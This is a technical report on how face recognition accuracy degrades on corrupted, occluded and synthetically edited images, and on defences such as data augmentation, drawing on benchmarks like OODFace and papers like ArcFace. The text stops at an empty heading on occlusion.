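# Defending face recognition against out-of-distribution inputs: data augmentation, robust training and vision-language models

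## How face recognition works and what makes an input out-of-distribution

Face recognition software identifies a person from an image of their face, or checks whether two images show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, banks to approve payments, and border agencies to match travellers with their passports. Most current systems rely on deep neural networks trained on very large collections of labelled photographs, and the best make fewer than one mistake in a hundred on the standard test images. They do worse when an image is noisy or blurred, when the face is partly covered, or when the image was taken decades after the one on file. Such images are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning that they differ systematically from the images in the network's training set.

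Face recognition takes two forms, which Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*, call verification and identification. Verification is the one-to-one task of deciding whether two images show the same person, and identification is the one-to-many task of finding which person in a database an image shows. Both depend on a similarity score for a pair of images. An identification system computes this score between the new image and every image in the database, known as the gallery, and ranks the results. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports, among other measures, rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the top result is the right person.

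### From photograph to decision

An automatic border gate compares a fresh camera image of a traveller with the passport photograph. A detector first finds the face and marks a few landmarks on it, usually five: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. An alignment step then rotates, scales and crops the image so that those landmarks fall in roughly the same place every time. This preparation makes recognition more accurate. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) scored 98.87% on a standard test with a fixed crop from the centre of each picture and 99.63% with a detector and alignment, which removed about two thirds of the errors.

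The encoder is the network that turns the aligned crop into an embedding, a vector of typically 512 numbers. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) describes how a surveillance scene of about 2 million pixel values is reduced to five landmarks, then to an aligned face of 12,544 pixels, then to 512 numbers, and finally to one score.

That score is usually the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle θ between the two embeddings. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If both vectors have length 1, it is the sum of the products of their matching entries. FaceNet uses the squared distance instead, but for vectors of length 1 that equals 2 − 2 cos θ, so the two measures rank pairs identically. The system declares a match if the similarity reaches a threshold fixed in advance.

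A toy example with three numbers instead of 512 shows how noise can make the system reject the right person. Suppose the passport photograph has the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the clean gate image has (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). Their similarity is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.64 + 0 × 0.48 = 0.872, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the gate opens. If sensor noise in the same shot changes its embedding to (0.6, 0, 0.8), the similarity falls to 0.36 and the gate stays shut, although a human guard might well recognise the person at a glance. The angle between the two embeddings has grown from 29° to 69°, which is past the 60° that corresponds to the threshold.

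Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 would let this traveller in, but also every stranger whose similarity to the passport photograph lies between those values. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) plotted the angles for several test sets and found that differences in pose and age pushed genuine pairs (two images of one person) further apart, into the range that impostor pairs (images of two people) also occupy.

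Noise can also prevent a system from detecting a face, so it never computes an embedding. *OODFace* (2024), by Kang, Chen and colleagues, reports that one commercial service detected no face in 48.9% of images with added Gaussian noise.

### How training shapes the embedding

An encoder gets its sense of which faces are close from a classification exercise. Developers collect images of many people, put a final layer on the network with one weight vector per person, and train the whole thing to name the right person for each image. The usual objective is the softmax loss, which for a single image is

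$$L_{\text{softmax}} = -\log\frac{\exp(z_y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(z_j)},\qquad z_j = W_j\cdot x + b_j$$

Here x is the embedding of the image, y the person it shows, and n the number of people in the training set. The score of person j is z_j, which combines that person's weight vector W_j with a constant b_j. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the correct person, so the loss shrinks as that probability approaches 1. Training lowers the average loss over many images. After training, the developers discard the final layer and keep the encoder, because the travellers at the gate were not among the n people.

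And that is the weak point of plain softmax. It rewards telling the training identities apart, and does not directly require that all images of one person lie close together, which is what a comparison between two strangers to the network depends on. Deng and colleagues dealt with this by moving everything onto angles. They set the constants b_j to zero and scaled every W_j and every x to length 1, so that each score becomes the cosine of the angle between image and person. Then they added a penalty to the angle of the correct person:

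$$L_{\text{ArcFace}} = -\log\frac{\exp(z_y)}{\exp(z_y)+\sum_{j\neq y}\exp(s\cos\theta_j)},\qquad z_y = s\cos(\theta_y+m)$$

θ_j is the angle between the image's embedding and the weight vector of person j, θ_y is the angle to the correct person, and z_y is now that person's score after the penalty. The factor s (64 in the paper) stretches the cosines, which otherwise run only from −1 to 1. The margin m is 0.5 radians, or about 28.6°. The sum runs over everyone else in the training set.

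Suppose an image is 60° from its own person's weight vector and 78.5° from the nearest rival's. Without the margin, the scores are 64 × 0.5 = 32 and 64 × 0.2 = 12.8, so the probability of the correct answer is practically 1 and training has nothing left to correct. With the margin, the correct person's angle counts as 88.6° and the score drops to about 1.5, far below the rival's. The image therefore counts as a bad mistake, and training keeps pulling it towards the correct weight vector. The two scores become equal only when the image's actual angle to that vector falls to just under 50°.

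Deng and colleagues compared ArcFace with a version without the margin, using the same training data and network. On photographs from LFW (the most common test set, described below), embeddings lay on average 28° from the centre of their own person's images with ArcFace, and 34° without the margin. Adding the margin barely changed the average distance from one person's centre to the nearest other person's, which rose from 65.6° to 66.6°. The gain on these photographs therefore came mostly from tighter clusters.

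Neither formula has a term for fog, compression or sunglasses. The loss pulls together the embeddings of each person's training images, but it doesn't directly constrain where other kinds of images fall in the embedding space. Later losses such as AdaFace adjust the margin according to image quality, but they too use only the training images.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Face recognition accuracy is usually reported on a balanced set of image pairs. The standard LFW test has 6,000 pairs, half showing the same person and half showing different people, so random guessing scores about 50%. Testers choose the threshold that works best on nine tenths of the pairs, apply it to the remaining tenth, and repeat until every tenth has been tested. The resulting percentage gives equal weight to false matches and false non-matches.

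Real systems do not weigh them equally. NIST, the US standards institute, suggests that a phone might reasonably let a random stranger unlock it once in 10,000 attempts. Evaluators therefore fix the false match rate (FMR), the share of impostor pairs that pass, and report the true match rate (TMR), the share of genuine pairs that pass at the same threshold t:

$$\text{FMR}(t)=\frac{\text{impostor pairs with similarity}\ \geq t}{\text{all impostor pairs}},\qquad \text{TMR}(t)=\frac{\text{genuine pairs with similarity}\ \geq t}{\text{all genuine pairs}}$$

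Many papers, including *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* (2018), use the term true accept rate (TAR) at a false accept rate (FAR), which means the same thing here.

A system with 99% accuracy can still reject many genuine pairs when its threshold is raised to keep strangers out. If the similarities of genuine and impostor pairs follow two bell curves of equal width, and a threshold halfway between them classifies 99% of each correctly, raising the threshold increases the share of genuine pairs rejected as follows.

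| Impostor pairs that pass (FMR) | Genuine pairs that pass (TMR) | Genuine pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 46% | 54% |

Real similarity scores are not normally distributed, so the exact values mean little, but the direction is right. *Face Search at Scale* (2015) reports that a commercial matcher scored 90.35% under the standard LFW protocol but accepted only 58.56% of genuine pairs at an FMR of 0.1% under a stricter protocol on LFW images. Systems have improved greatly since then, but the scores of Deng and colleagues' best-known model still fall on harder tests: 99.83% on LFW, a TMR of 95.6% at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 on the harder IJB-C collection, and a TMR of 78.6% at an FMR of 1 in a billion on a test with 0.4 trillion pairs. The three tests use different images, so the stricter threshold explains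 only part of the fall.

Searches require a very low false match rate (FMR). At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, comparing one face with a gallery of a million strangers produces about 100 false matches.

Deployed systems must also meet strict requirements. Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, a paper from the identity-verification vendor Sumsub, reports that the FMR may be at most 1 in 10,000 under both the US federal identity guidelines and the FIDO Alliance's certification for consumer devices, and 1 in 2,000 at the EU's borders. LFW has too few impostor pairs to test this, since an FMR of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to only a third of a pair out of its 3,000. *Learning Face Representation from Scratch* (2014) had already pointed out this shortage. The BLUFR test protocol forms many more pairs from the whole LFW collection, about 157,000 genuine and 47 million impostor pairs according to *Face Recognition*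 (2016). Marshalkin instead reports results mainly at an FMR of 1%, which leaves enough pairs for usable statistics but is a hundred times laxer than the American standard. Marshalkin also notes that the best recognisers reject under 1% of genuine pairs at 1 in 10,000 on academic benchmarks. High accuracy on decent photographs therefore need not hide many errors at strict FMRs, and the concern is instead pictures that push genuine pairs towards the threshold.

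### Corruptions, variations and attacks

Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on the training set as well as the picture, and it is a matter of degree. Schroff and colleagues shrank their test faces and measured the true match rate at a false match rate of 0.1%. It was 86.4% for pictures of 65,536 pixels, 84.5% at 14,400 and 79.5% at 6,400, but fell to 37.8% at 1,600 pixels (40 by 40). JPEG compression reduced the rate modestly down to quality 20 and steeply at quality 10. They had trained the network on inputs of 220 by 220 pixels and suggested that training on smaller faces might extend the usable range.

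Small size and heavy compression are examples of common corruptions, which *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) defines as changes to an image's appearance that leave its meaning alone. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made them a standard test for general image classifiers. Kang and colleagues adapted the idea to faces with 20 corruptions, which they sort by cause:

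- lighting and weather, such as fog or low contrast;
- the sensor, such as defocus or a colour shift;
- movement, such as motion blur;
- data and processing, which covers several kinds of noise as well as JPEG compression;
- occlusion, such as frost or mud on the lens, or an object in front of the face.

Appearance variations change the face that the camera records. Kang and colleagues include ten, covering age, expression, head pose, and accessories or makeup. They produced most of these with generative editing software because photographs of the same person at controlled ages and angles are hard to obtain.

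Adversarial perturbations are changes that someone computes to make the system fail, often using the network's own gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output. Kilany and Mahfouz separate attackers who want to avoid recognition from attackers who want to pass as someone else. Both kinds of attacker intend the change to be invisible to a human observer. An attacker moves the embedding in the direction that does the most harm, while sensor noise has no such aim, so a system that resists one may not resist the other. This report is about corruptions and appearance variations, which arise without an attacker, but it also covers adversarial training because a method built against attacks may also help with ordinary noise. The difference between an appearance variation and an attack depends partly on intent, since most people who wear glasses aren't trying to disguise themselves, but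 a few are.

### The test sets

Most of the evidence on defences comes from a handful of collections. The sizes below are from Deng and colleagues.

- **LFW** (Labeled Faces in the Wild): 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, mostly public figures, of mixed but generally adequate quality.
- **CFP-FP**: 7,000 images of 500 people, pairing a frontal view with a profile.
- **CPLFW**: 11,652 images of the LFW identities, chosen for large differences in pose.
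- **AgeDB**: 16,488 images of 568 people; the usual test, AgeDB-30, uses pairs taken 30 years apart.
- **YTF** (YouTube Faces): 3,425 video clips of 1,595 people, compared clip with clip or by single frames.
- **TinyFace**: very small, naturally low-resolution faces from the web, tested by identification.
- **IJB-S**: surveillance video, in which faces are often distant, blurred and badly angled.

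Only the last two consist mainly of images that were poor when the camera took them. To study corruption on the others, researchers artificially degrade good photographs. This gives them exact control over the severity, but synthetic fog may not behave like real fog. Good conditions also improve results in official tests. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes its low error rates to mostly excellent mugshots taken with an attendant present, and warns of lower accuracy elsewhere.

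### Where a defence can act

A developer who controls the training can add noisy, covered or synthetic faces to the training data so that fewer inputs count as unusual. The developer can also change the training objective, for instance by varying the margin m from image to image or by training on perturbed inputs. Both methods require retraining the encoder, which is expensive and which customers of a commercial service cannot do.

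That customer can still filter noise out of the input image or restore the face before the encoder receives it. An operator with access to the deployed model can adapt it to the incoming images or have it reject those too poor to judge. The remaining option is to use a different encoder, such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with text from the web, or a chat model that accepts images. These models were trained on a far wider range of images than any face dataset contains, but not primarily to tell people apart.

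## How far accuracy falls on corrupted and altered faces

Kang and colleagues made OODFace by altering images from three standard test sets, LFW, CFP-FP and YTF. YTF contains videos, so they used the middle frame of each. They applied their 20 corruptions and 10 appearance variations at five levels of severity, which produced 150 altered versions of each test set. They measured the accuracy of 19 open models on all of these versions, and tested three commercial services, from Aliyun, iFLYTEK and Tencent, only on the LFW versions.

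Gaussian noise adds a random value to every pixel, with a standard deviation of 8% of the full brightness range at level 1 and 38% at level 5. Random occlusion draws ellipses over 5% of the picture at level 1 and 25% at level 5.

Kang and colleagues aligned the faces before corrupting them, so the open models received a properly cropped face however heavy the noise. A real camera system first has to find the face in the noisy picture.

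They describe altering whole test sets, so both images in each pair are presumably corrupted, although the paper never states this outright. A border gate instead compares a possibly poor camera image with a good passport photograph. To imitate that situation, *Unravelling the Effect of Image Distortions for Biased Prediction* (2021) and *FaceMoE* (2026) degrade only one image in each comparison. It isn't obvious which arrangement is harder. With two noisy images, the encoder can go wrong on either one, but the noise may also push both embeddings in the same direction, which would make both genuine pairs and pairs of strangers look more similar.

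### Clean accuracy as a guide to robustness

To compare models, Kang and colleagues calculate the relative corruption error (RCE), the share of its clean accuracy that a model loses:

$$\text{RCE}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{cor}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Acc_clean is the accuracy on the original pairs, and Acc_cor is the mean accuracy over all 20 corruptions and five levels. The 2024 model TopoFR scores 99.78% on clean LFW pairs and 92.49% on corrupted ones, so its RCE is (99.78 − 92.49) / 99.78 = 7.3%. The older ArcFace is less accurate than TopoFR on clean pairs, at 99.50%, but more accurate on corrupted ones, at 95.16%, so its RCE is (99.50 − 95.16) / 99.50 = 4.4%.

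In comparisons like this, clean accuracy helps to spot a poor model but is not much use for choosing among good ones. Kang and colleagues conclude that robustness to corruption is uncorrelated with clean accuracy, but their own averages support only the weaker claim. Across all 19 models, the Spearman correlation between clean and corrupted accuracy is about 0.7, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. Among the ten models that score at least 99.5% on clean pairs, it is about 0.4. Those ten lie within 0.33 percentage points of each other, or 20 pairs out of 6,000, so clean LFW accuracy barely distinguishes them.

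The RCE also understates severe failures, since a model that guesses at random still gets half the pairs right. On salt-and-pepper noise, TopoFR scores 70.70%, an RCE of 29%, but it has lost 58% of its advantage over guessing.

Most of the loss comes at the higher levels, as the mean LFW accuracies of four models show.

| Model | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
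| AdaFace | 99.83% | 99.75% | 99.43% | 98.46% | 95.57% | 90.64% |
| ArcFace | 99.50% | 99.03% | 98.26% | 96.73% | 93.44% | 88.33% |
| TopoFR | 99.78% | 99.31% | 97.63% | 94.37% | 88.64% | 82.51% |
| SphereFace | 98.20% | 94.52% | 90.13% | 85.01% | 79.11% | 74.39% |

At level 1, the three better models each lose less than half a point of accuracy, and TopoFR stays ahead of ArcFace until level 2. But even this small drop almost doubles ArcFace's error rate, from 0.50% to 0.97%. Under the simple bell-curve model of strict thresholds, that change would raise the share of genuine pairs rejected from about 8% to about 17% at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. OODFace reports only balanced accuracy, so it cannot confirm this estimate, but "mild" corruption may matter more at a bank or a border than the table suggests.

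AdaFace's reported accuracy is inconsistent. Its results at the five levels average 96.77%, but the paper's main results list 95.20%. The corresponding figures for the other three models agree. AdaFace leads ArcFace by 1.6 points if the average is right, or by 0.04 if the main results are.

The ranking of the 19 models under corruption is clearer on CFP-FP, where AdaFace has the highest average accuracy at 91.35%. ArcFace, second on LFW, is seventh on CFP-FP with 87.69%, so a model's rank on one corrupted test set is only a rough guide to its rank on another.

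### Which corruptions do the most damage

Noise lowers accuracy the most, by a wide margin. The next table gives the average, lowest and highest of the 19 published model scores on LFW for ten of the corruptions, pooled over all five levels.

| Corruption | Mean of 19 models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 72.6% | 59.5% | 88.9% |
| Shot noise | 81.3% | 70.2% | 93.0% |
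| Gaussian noise | 83.6% | 73.1% | 93.2% |
| Impulse noise | 85.0% | 72.9% | 94.7% |
| Defocus blur | 86.9% | 79.7% | 94.3% |
| Speckle noise | 87.3% | 74.6% | 95.9% |
| Low contrast | 89.2% | 83.8% | 99.1% |
| Random occlusion | 93.2% | 86.1% | 98.4% |
| JPEG compression | 98.6% | 95.4% | 99.5% |
| Colour shift | 99.2% | 97.1% | 99.8% |

Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. It ranks as the most damaging corruption, but that ranking is less certain than it looks because the settings in the paper can hardly be right. Kang and colleagues give its density as 0.01% of pixels at level 1 and 0.5% at level 5. In an aligned face of 12,544 pixels, 0.01% is about one pixel, yet level 1 lowers the accuracy of ShuffleNet, a small network for phones, from 99.43% to 83.82%. Impulse noise, the colour version, has a stated density of 3% to 27% and does less harm. Perhaps the percent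 sign is a mistake and the true range is 1% to 50%. That would explain the results at the upper levels, but not why level 1 already does more damage than impulse noise at 3%. Noise would still top the table without this result, because shot, Gaussian and impulse noise come next.

The text also doesn't match the numbers for defocus blur. Kang and colleagues describe its effect on most models as negligible, but it lowers the models' average accuracy more than speckle noise does.

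Earlier studies found a similar pattern in older networks. Karahan, Kılınç Yıldırım and colleagues (2016), in *How Image Degradations Affect Deep CNN-based Face Recognition?*, reported significant losses from blur, noise and occlusion but little effect from colour distortion. Grm, Štruc and colleagues (2017), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Deep Learning Models for Face Recognition*, also found that noise and blur were harmful, while compression did little harm. In their tests, high levels of brightness hurt accuracy and contrast mattered little, whereas OODFace found the reverse. This is probably because the corruptions were applied at different strengths. OODFace's level 5 leaves only 5% of the original contrast, and any ranking of corruptions depends on how severe each one is made.

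The models also differ widely at that extreme. ShuffleNet is close to guessing at 51.43%, ArcFace scores 71.97%, and AdaFace still scores 98.37%. The faces evidently remain recognisable, but most of the networks fail to use the identifying information that is left.

Kang and colleagues suggest that noise does so much harm because the networks rely too heavily on fine detail, which noise scrambles. Their evidence is a plot of embeddings before and after corruption, which shows that the embeddings move but not why. They also attribute ArcFace's strength against noise to its margin loss. But a second network they tested, trained with the same loss, scored 87.05% under Gaussian noise, compared with 93.21% for ArcFace, so the network design or the training data must matter too.

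The effect of occlusion depends heavily on which part of the face is covered. *Unravelling the Effect of Image Distortions for Biased Prediction* covered one facial region at a time and compared accuracy between two gender groups. With the mouth covered, ArcFace verified 99.76% of pairs correctly in one group and 98.10% in the other. With the nose covered, the figures were 92.40% and 74.96%. OODFace places its ellipses at random, so its averages mix harmless positions with very damaging ones.

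### Commercial services and missed faces

Because a commercial service may find no face in a picture, Kang and colleagues report three numbers for each one: the rejection rate, the accuracy on the images that the service accepts, and the overall success rate, which follows from the other two:

$$\text{overall success}=(1-\text{rejection rate})\times\text{accuracy on accepted images}$$

Under Gaussian noise, Tencent rejects 48.87% of the images and is right on 95.94% of the rest, so its overall success rate is 49.05% (0.5113 × 0.9594). The other services reject more, as the following selection shows.

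| Images | Aliyun: rejected | Aliyun: overall success | iFLYTEK: rejected | iFLYTEK: overall success | Tencent: rejected | Tencent: overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.00% | 99.65% | 0.00% | 97.99% | 0.00% | 99.75% |
| JPEG compression | 0.54% | 99.18% | 0.03% | 96.27% | 0.13% | 99.43% |
| Fog | 44.27% | 55.29% | 7.36% | 85.37% | 17.11% | 80.90% |
| Random occlusion | 39.91% | 58.81% | 29.54% | 61.21% | 40.36% | 58.91% |
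| Gaussian noise | 89.96% | 9.95% | 71.75% | 25.89% | 48.87% | 49.05% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 100.00% | 0.00% | 98.95% | 0.95% | 86.03% | 9.30% |
| Mean of 20 corruptions | 35.31% | 64.27% | 25.68% | 69.72% | 19.94% | 78.61% |

Almost all of Aliyun's failures are rejections. On the 19 corruptions where it accepted any images, its accuracy on accepted images averaged 99.2%. The published average of 94.47% is lower because it counts the condition in which Aliyun rejected every image as zero. Measuring accuracy only on accepted images makes a service that rejects many images look better, because the images it rejects are probably the hardest.

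These results show that noise can stop a service from detecting a face, however good its encoder is. They are not evidence that commercial recognisers are worse than open ones, because the open models were given aligned faces and could not reject any, while the services had to find the face themselves. The overall success rate also counts every rejection as a mistake, even though rejecting an impostor is correct and a genuine traveller rejected at a gate can try again or queue for an officer.

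Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) studied face detection on its own in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*. They tested Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's detection services as of July 2021, along with three academic detectors, MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face. They applied 15 standard corruptions at five levels of severity to 66,662 photographs from four collections, producing about 5 million images.

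Because the photographs had no hand-drawn face outlines to check against, Dooley and colleagues scored how well the box a detector drew on the corrupted image overlapped with the one it drew on the clean image. This isolates the effect of the corruption. But the score ignores faces the detector missed in the clean image, and it penalises small shifts in the box even if the recogniser could have worked with them.

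All six detectors were vulnerable to image corruption. The commercial ones as a group did better than the academic ones on every collection, though MogFace, an academic detector, beat all three commercial ones on one collection. Noise was the worst corruption for five of the six detectors on Adience, a collection of cropped faces. An earlier version of the study, *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021), found that Google's service coped better with noise than its two rivals, and suggested that it might clean up the image first.

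On two other collections, zoom blur was the worst corruption for every detector. The open recognisers in OODFace lose little accuracy to it, averaging 98.7%. The difference probably comes from the images, because zoom blur smears the edges of an image more than the centre. It therefore does little to an aligned face in the middle of a crop and more to a face near the edge of a scene. A defence that makes only the encoder more robust would not fix these detection failures.

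Corruption also affected some groups more than others. It disrupted detection more for the oldest group than for middle-aged people in every comparison. In the one collection that recorded skin type, it disrupted detection more for people with darker skin on all six detectors. Masculine-presenting people fared worse in 19 of 24 combinations of detector and collection, which surprised Dooley and colleagues because earlier audits had mostly found recognition systems biased against women.

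### The realism of the edited faces

The ten appearance variations seem much easier than the corruptions. On LFW, AdaFace averages 97.47% accuracy across them, and even SphereFace averages 94.81%. The commercial services rejected none of these images and averaged between 94.42% and 97.33%. Kang and colleagues attribute the mild effect to the variety of ages, poses and expressions in the training data.

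The results at individual levels raise doubts. At level 1, AdaFace falls from 99.83% to between 96.79% and 96.86% on all eight edits of age, expression and head pose. Making the face older lowers accuracy as much as making it younger, and closing the eyes lowers it as much as opening them. All 19 models, from the best to the worst, lose between 3.0 and 3.3 points on each of these edits at level 1. From level 1 to level 5, AdaFace loses at most another 1.1 points. Glasses, a fringe and makeup, which Kang and colleagues added with different software, lower its accuracy by less than 0.2 points at level 1.

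A real change of age or pose should hurt weak models more than strong ones, and large changes should hurt much more than small ones. The measured losses don't follow this pattern. A likelier explanation is that the editing software damages a small share of the faces whatever edit it performs, though this is an inference that nobody has tested. The tools for these eight edits represent a photograph inside a generative model and change it there, and some faces may come out looking like someone else. If so, most of the measured loss is a poor guide to how ageing or expression affects recognition. This would also explain why Kang and colleagues find that accuracy on variations closely follows clean accuracy, because the order of the models cannot change much if they all lose the same 3 points.

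Accuracy also falls on real profile photographs. On CFP-FP without any corruption, AdaFace scores 95.45% and SphereFace 79.80%, which are 4 and 18 points below their LFW scores. OODFace's generated head rotations lower both models' accuracy by about 3 points. The two tests use different people. CFP-FP also pairs a profile with a frontal view, while OODFace presumably turns both faces the same way, which may be why the generated version is so much easier.

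Kang and colleagues checked their generated ageing against real photographs from AgeDB. Four models scored between 96.1% and 96.6% on the generated faces, between 94.0% and 95.5% on real young faces, and between 96.0% and 97.0% on real old ones. They conclude that the synthetic and real results are consistent. But all the real scores are multiples of 0.5 points, which suggests a test of only about 200 pairs. With so few pairs, the standard error is about 1.5 points, as large as the gap between the best and worst model on young faces. The check also had no clean baseline for the AgeDB pictures, so it compares final scores rather than the losses due to age, and it covers none of the 20 corruptions.

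*An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023) applied the same changes in resolution, blur, compression, noise and brightness to real and computer-generated faces, and found that accuracy on the two could differ substantially. Adjusting the strength of each degradation on the generated faces could make the two accuracy curves match. Synthetic tests can therefore replace real ones, but only after someone has calibrated them against real data.

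### Combined degradations and naturally poor images

OODFace applies one alteration at a time, but a frame from a cheap camera at night may be dark, noisy, blurred and compressed at once. The combined loss in accuracy may not equal the sum of the separate losses. *Analyzing the Effect of Combined Degradations on Face Recognition* (2024) tested single and combined degradations on LFW, including under- and overexposure. Combinations lowered accuracy significantly even when a degradation had a negligible effect on its own. *Printed and Scanned* (2026), a paper on detecting passport photographs that blend two people's faces, cites similar findings from searches, where dark sunglasses hurt identification about as much as severe blur, and more when the image had other faults. JPEG compression and colour shift, which look harmless in OODFace, may therefore still reduce accuracy when combined with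 other alterations.

A realistic mixture of degradations is hard to design because nobody recorded what went wrong in most poor photographs. *Proxies for Distortion and Consistency with Applications for Real-World Image Restoration* (2025) trains a network to estimate the degradations in a real picture, then applies them to clean faces. Kang and colleagues set their severities by hand and checked that a person could still recognise the faces. The estimated mixtures could show which of those severities occur in practice.

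Models can also be tested on images that were poor from the start. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) lists two datasets of this kind, TinyFace and IJB-S, among those prominent in recent research. Within OODFace, YTF provides a milder test of the same kind. Models score lower on its uncorrupted video frames than on LFW or CFP-FP, and they differ more from one another under corruption. ArcFace has the highest clean accuracy on YTF and resists noise best, but it is also among the models that lose the most accuracy under the generated appearance variations, where AdaFace does best. Clean accuracy therefore doesn't reliably predict performance under these variations on lower-quality images either.

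Newer models can still lose much of their accuracy on heavily blurred faces. *FaceMoE* describes a network for low-resolution faces that divides the work among several specialised subnetworks. With mild blur on one image of each pair, its LFW accuracy hardly changed, from 99.75% to 99.71%. With blur five times as wide, accuracy fell to 76.53% on LFW and from 97.45% to 55.90% on the age-gap test AgeDB-30, where the result was not far above guessing. The paper's explanation is that performance drops sharply only once the information about identity is beyond recovery. The scores alone can't establish that, because one network can fail on faces that another recognises. On OODFace's lowest-contrast images, several networks did about as well as guessing, while AdaFace made almost no errors.

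## Data augmentation: training on degraded, occluded and synthetic faces

AdaFace's results at very low contrast show that even a poor image can contain enough information to identify the person. The most direct way to teach a network to use that information is data augmentation, in which the developer alters the training photographs, for instance by blurring them or covering part of the face, but keeps each one labeled with the person's name.

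Ordinary training lowers the average loss over pairs (x, y) of an image and the person it shows. Augmentation replaces x with t(x), where the training program draws the transformation t at random from a set T:

$$\min_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(F_\psi(t(x)),\,y)\big]$$

F_ψ is the network with weights ψ, L is a loss such as ArcFace's, and E is an average. Augmentation keeps the loss, the network and the labels the same and changes only the distribution of training images, so that it includes blurred faces that were previously outside it.

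In *Towards Universal Representation Learning for Deep Face Recognition*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2020) apply Gaussian blur to training images, cover parts of them with black blocks, and use a 3D face model to turn the head by 40 to 60 degrees. Each change has a 30% chance of being applied. If the draws are independent, about 34% of the images stay unaltered (0.7³) and about 3% undergo all three (0.3³).

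In each training step, the program loads a batch of photographs and picks a random transformation for each. Suppose it blurs a photograph of person 17. The embedding of the sharp version was 40° from that person's weight vector, but the embedding of the blurred version is 65° away. ArcFace adds its margin of 28.6° to make this 93.6°, so the loss is large. The program adjusts the network to bring the blurred image's embedding closer to the weight vector, and also moves the weight vector slightly towards that embedding. The next time the program loads the photograph, it picks a new transformation, which may leave the image sharp or put a black block over one eye. Over many rounds, training favours features that persist through all of these changes.

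### When a transformation removes the identity

Augmentation assumes that t(x) still shows person y, and a strong enough blur makes this false. Suppose that photographs of two people turn into the same grey smear. The network then receives one input with two different labels, and the best it can do is give each person a probability of one half. Under plain softmax, its average loss on these images cannot fall below ln 2, or about 0.69. If the smear could equally well be any of 90,000 people, the minimum is ln 90,000, or about 11.4. In general, the minimum is the conditional entropy

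$$H(Y\mid t(X)) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(Y\mid t(X))\big]$$

which measures how uncertain the identity Y remains once the altered image t(X) is known. It is close to zero for a sharp photograph, and degrading an image further can only raise it or leave it unchanged.

Training still adjusts the network to lower the loss. The smears can pull the two people's weight vectors closer together, which weakens a distinction the network could make on sharp images. Or the network may learn to rely on something other than the face, such as the background colour.

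Shi and colleagues trained a small 18-layer network on 600,000 photographs and tested it on artificially altered faces. Its accuracy fell as they added more kinds of augmentation to the training, even though the tests included each kind. To fix this, they replaced the constant s in the margin loss with a confidence value that the network estimates for each image, so that an image with low confidence has less influence on its person's weight vector. With this loss and an embedding divided into 16 parts, each with its own confidence, accuracy rose with every added kind of augmentation.

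### Blur, noise and low resolution

Simple degradations take almost no compute. The program imitates a distant face by shrinking a photograph and enlarging it again. Images in the TinyFace dataset average 20 by 16 pixels, or 320 in all, compared with 12,544 in a standard aligned face. The program imitates noise by adding a random value to each pixel, and compression by saving the picture as a low-quality JPEG and reading it back.

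Shi and colleagues also trained a 100-layer network on 4.8 million celebrity photographs from the web collection MS-Celeb-1M. The table gives their results with and without the three kinds of augmentation. The last two columns show rank-1 search accuracy.

| Training | LFW | CFP-FP | TinyFace | IJB-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.75% | 98.16% | 46.75% | 37.14% |
| Baseline with augmentation | 99.70% | 98.35% | 55.26% | 51.27% |
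| Augmentation and confidence values | 99.78% | 98.30% | 57.11% | 59.87% |
| Full method | 99.78% | 98.64% | 63.89% | 61.98% |
| Full method without augmentation | 99.68% | 98.00% | 35.05% | 50.00% |

Augmentation alone adds 8.5 points on TinyFace and 14 on IJB-S, but leads to three more errors on LFW's 6,000 pairs. The last row suggests that the altered images are essential to the method, at least on TinyFace, where everything else combined does worse than the baseline.

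The IJB-S gain probably overstates what augmentation would add to a good model. Shi and colleagues also tested the published ArcFace model, which was trained without such augmentation. It scored 57.36% on the same IJB-S searches, 20 points above their baseline and 6 above the baseline with augmentation. Some of the gain may also come from longer training, because they trained the augmented models for 27 passes through the data, to make sure that training converged, and the others for 18.

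LFW is too easy to show that augmentation reduces accuracy on good photographs. MegaFace is a harder test of the same kind, in which each person must be identified among a million strangers. Augmentation lowered rank-1 accuracy on MegaFace from 80.03% to 78.10%, and the full method recovered only part of the loss.

None of these three transformations adds noise, the most damaging corruption in OODFace. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained classifiers on small photographs of objects, some with impulse noise and the rest with motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until almost none of the training images were noisy. If the same holds for faces, a developer could add a little of many degradations and leave most of the training set clean.

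### Occlusion and face masks

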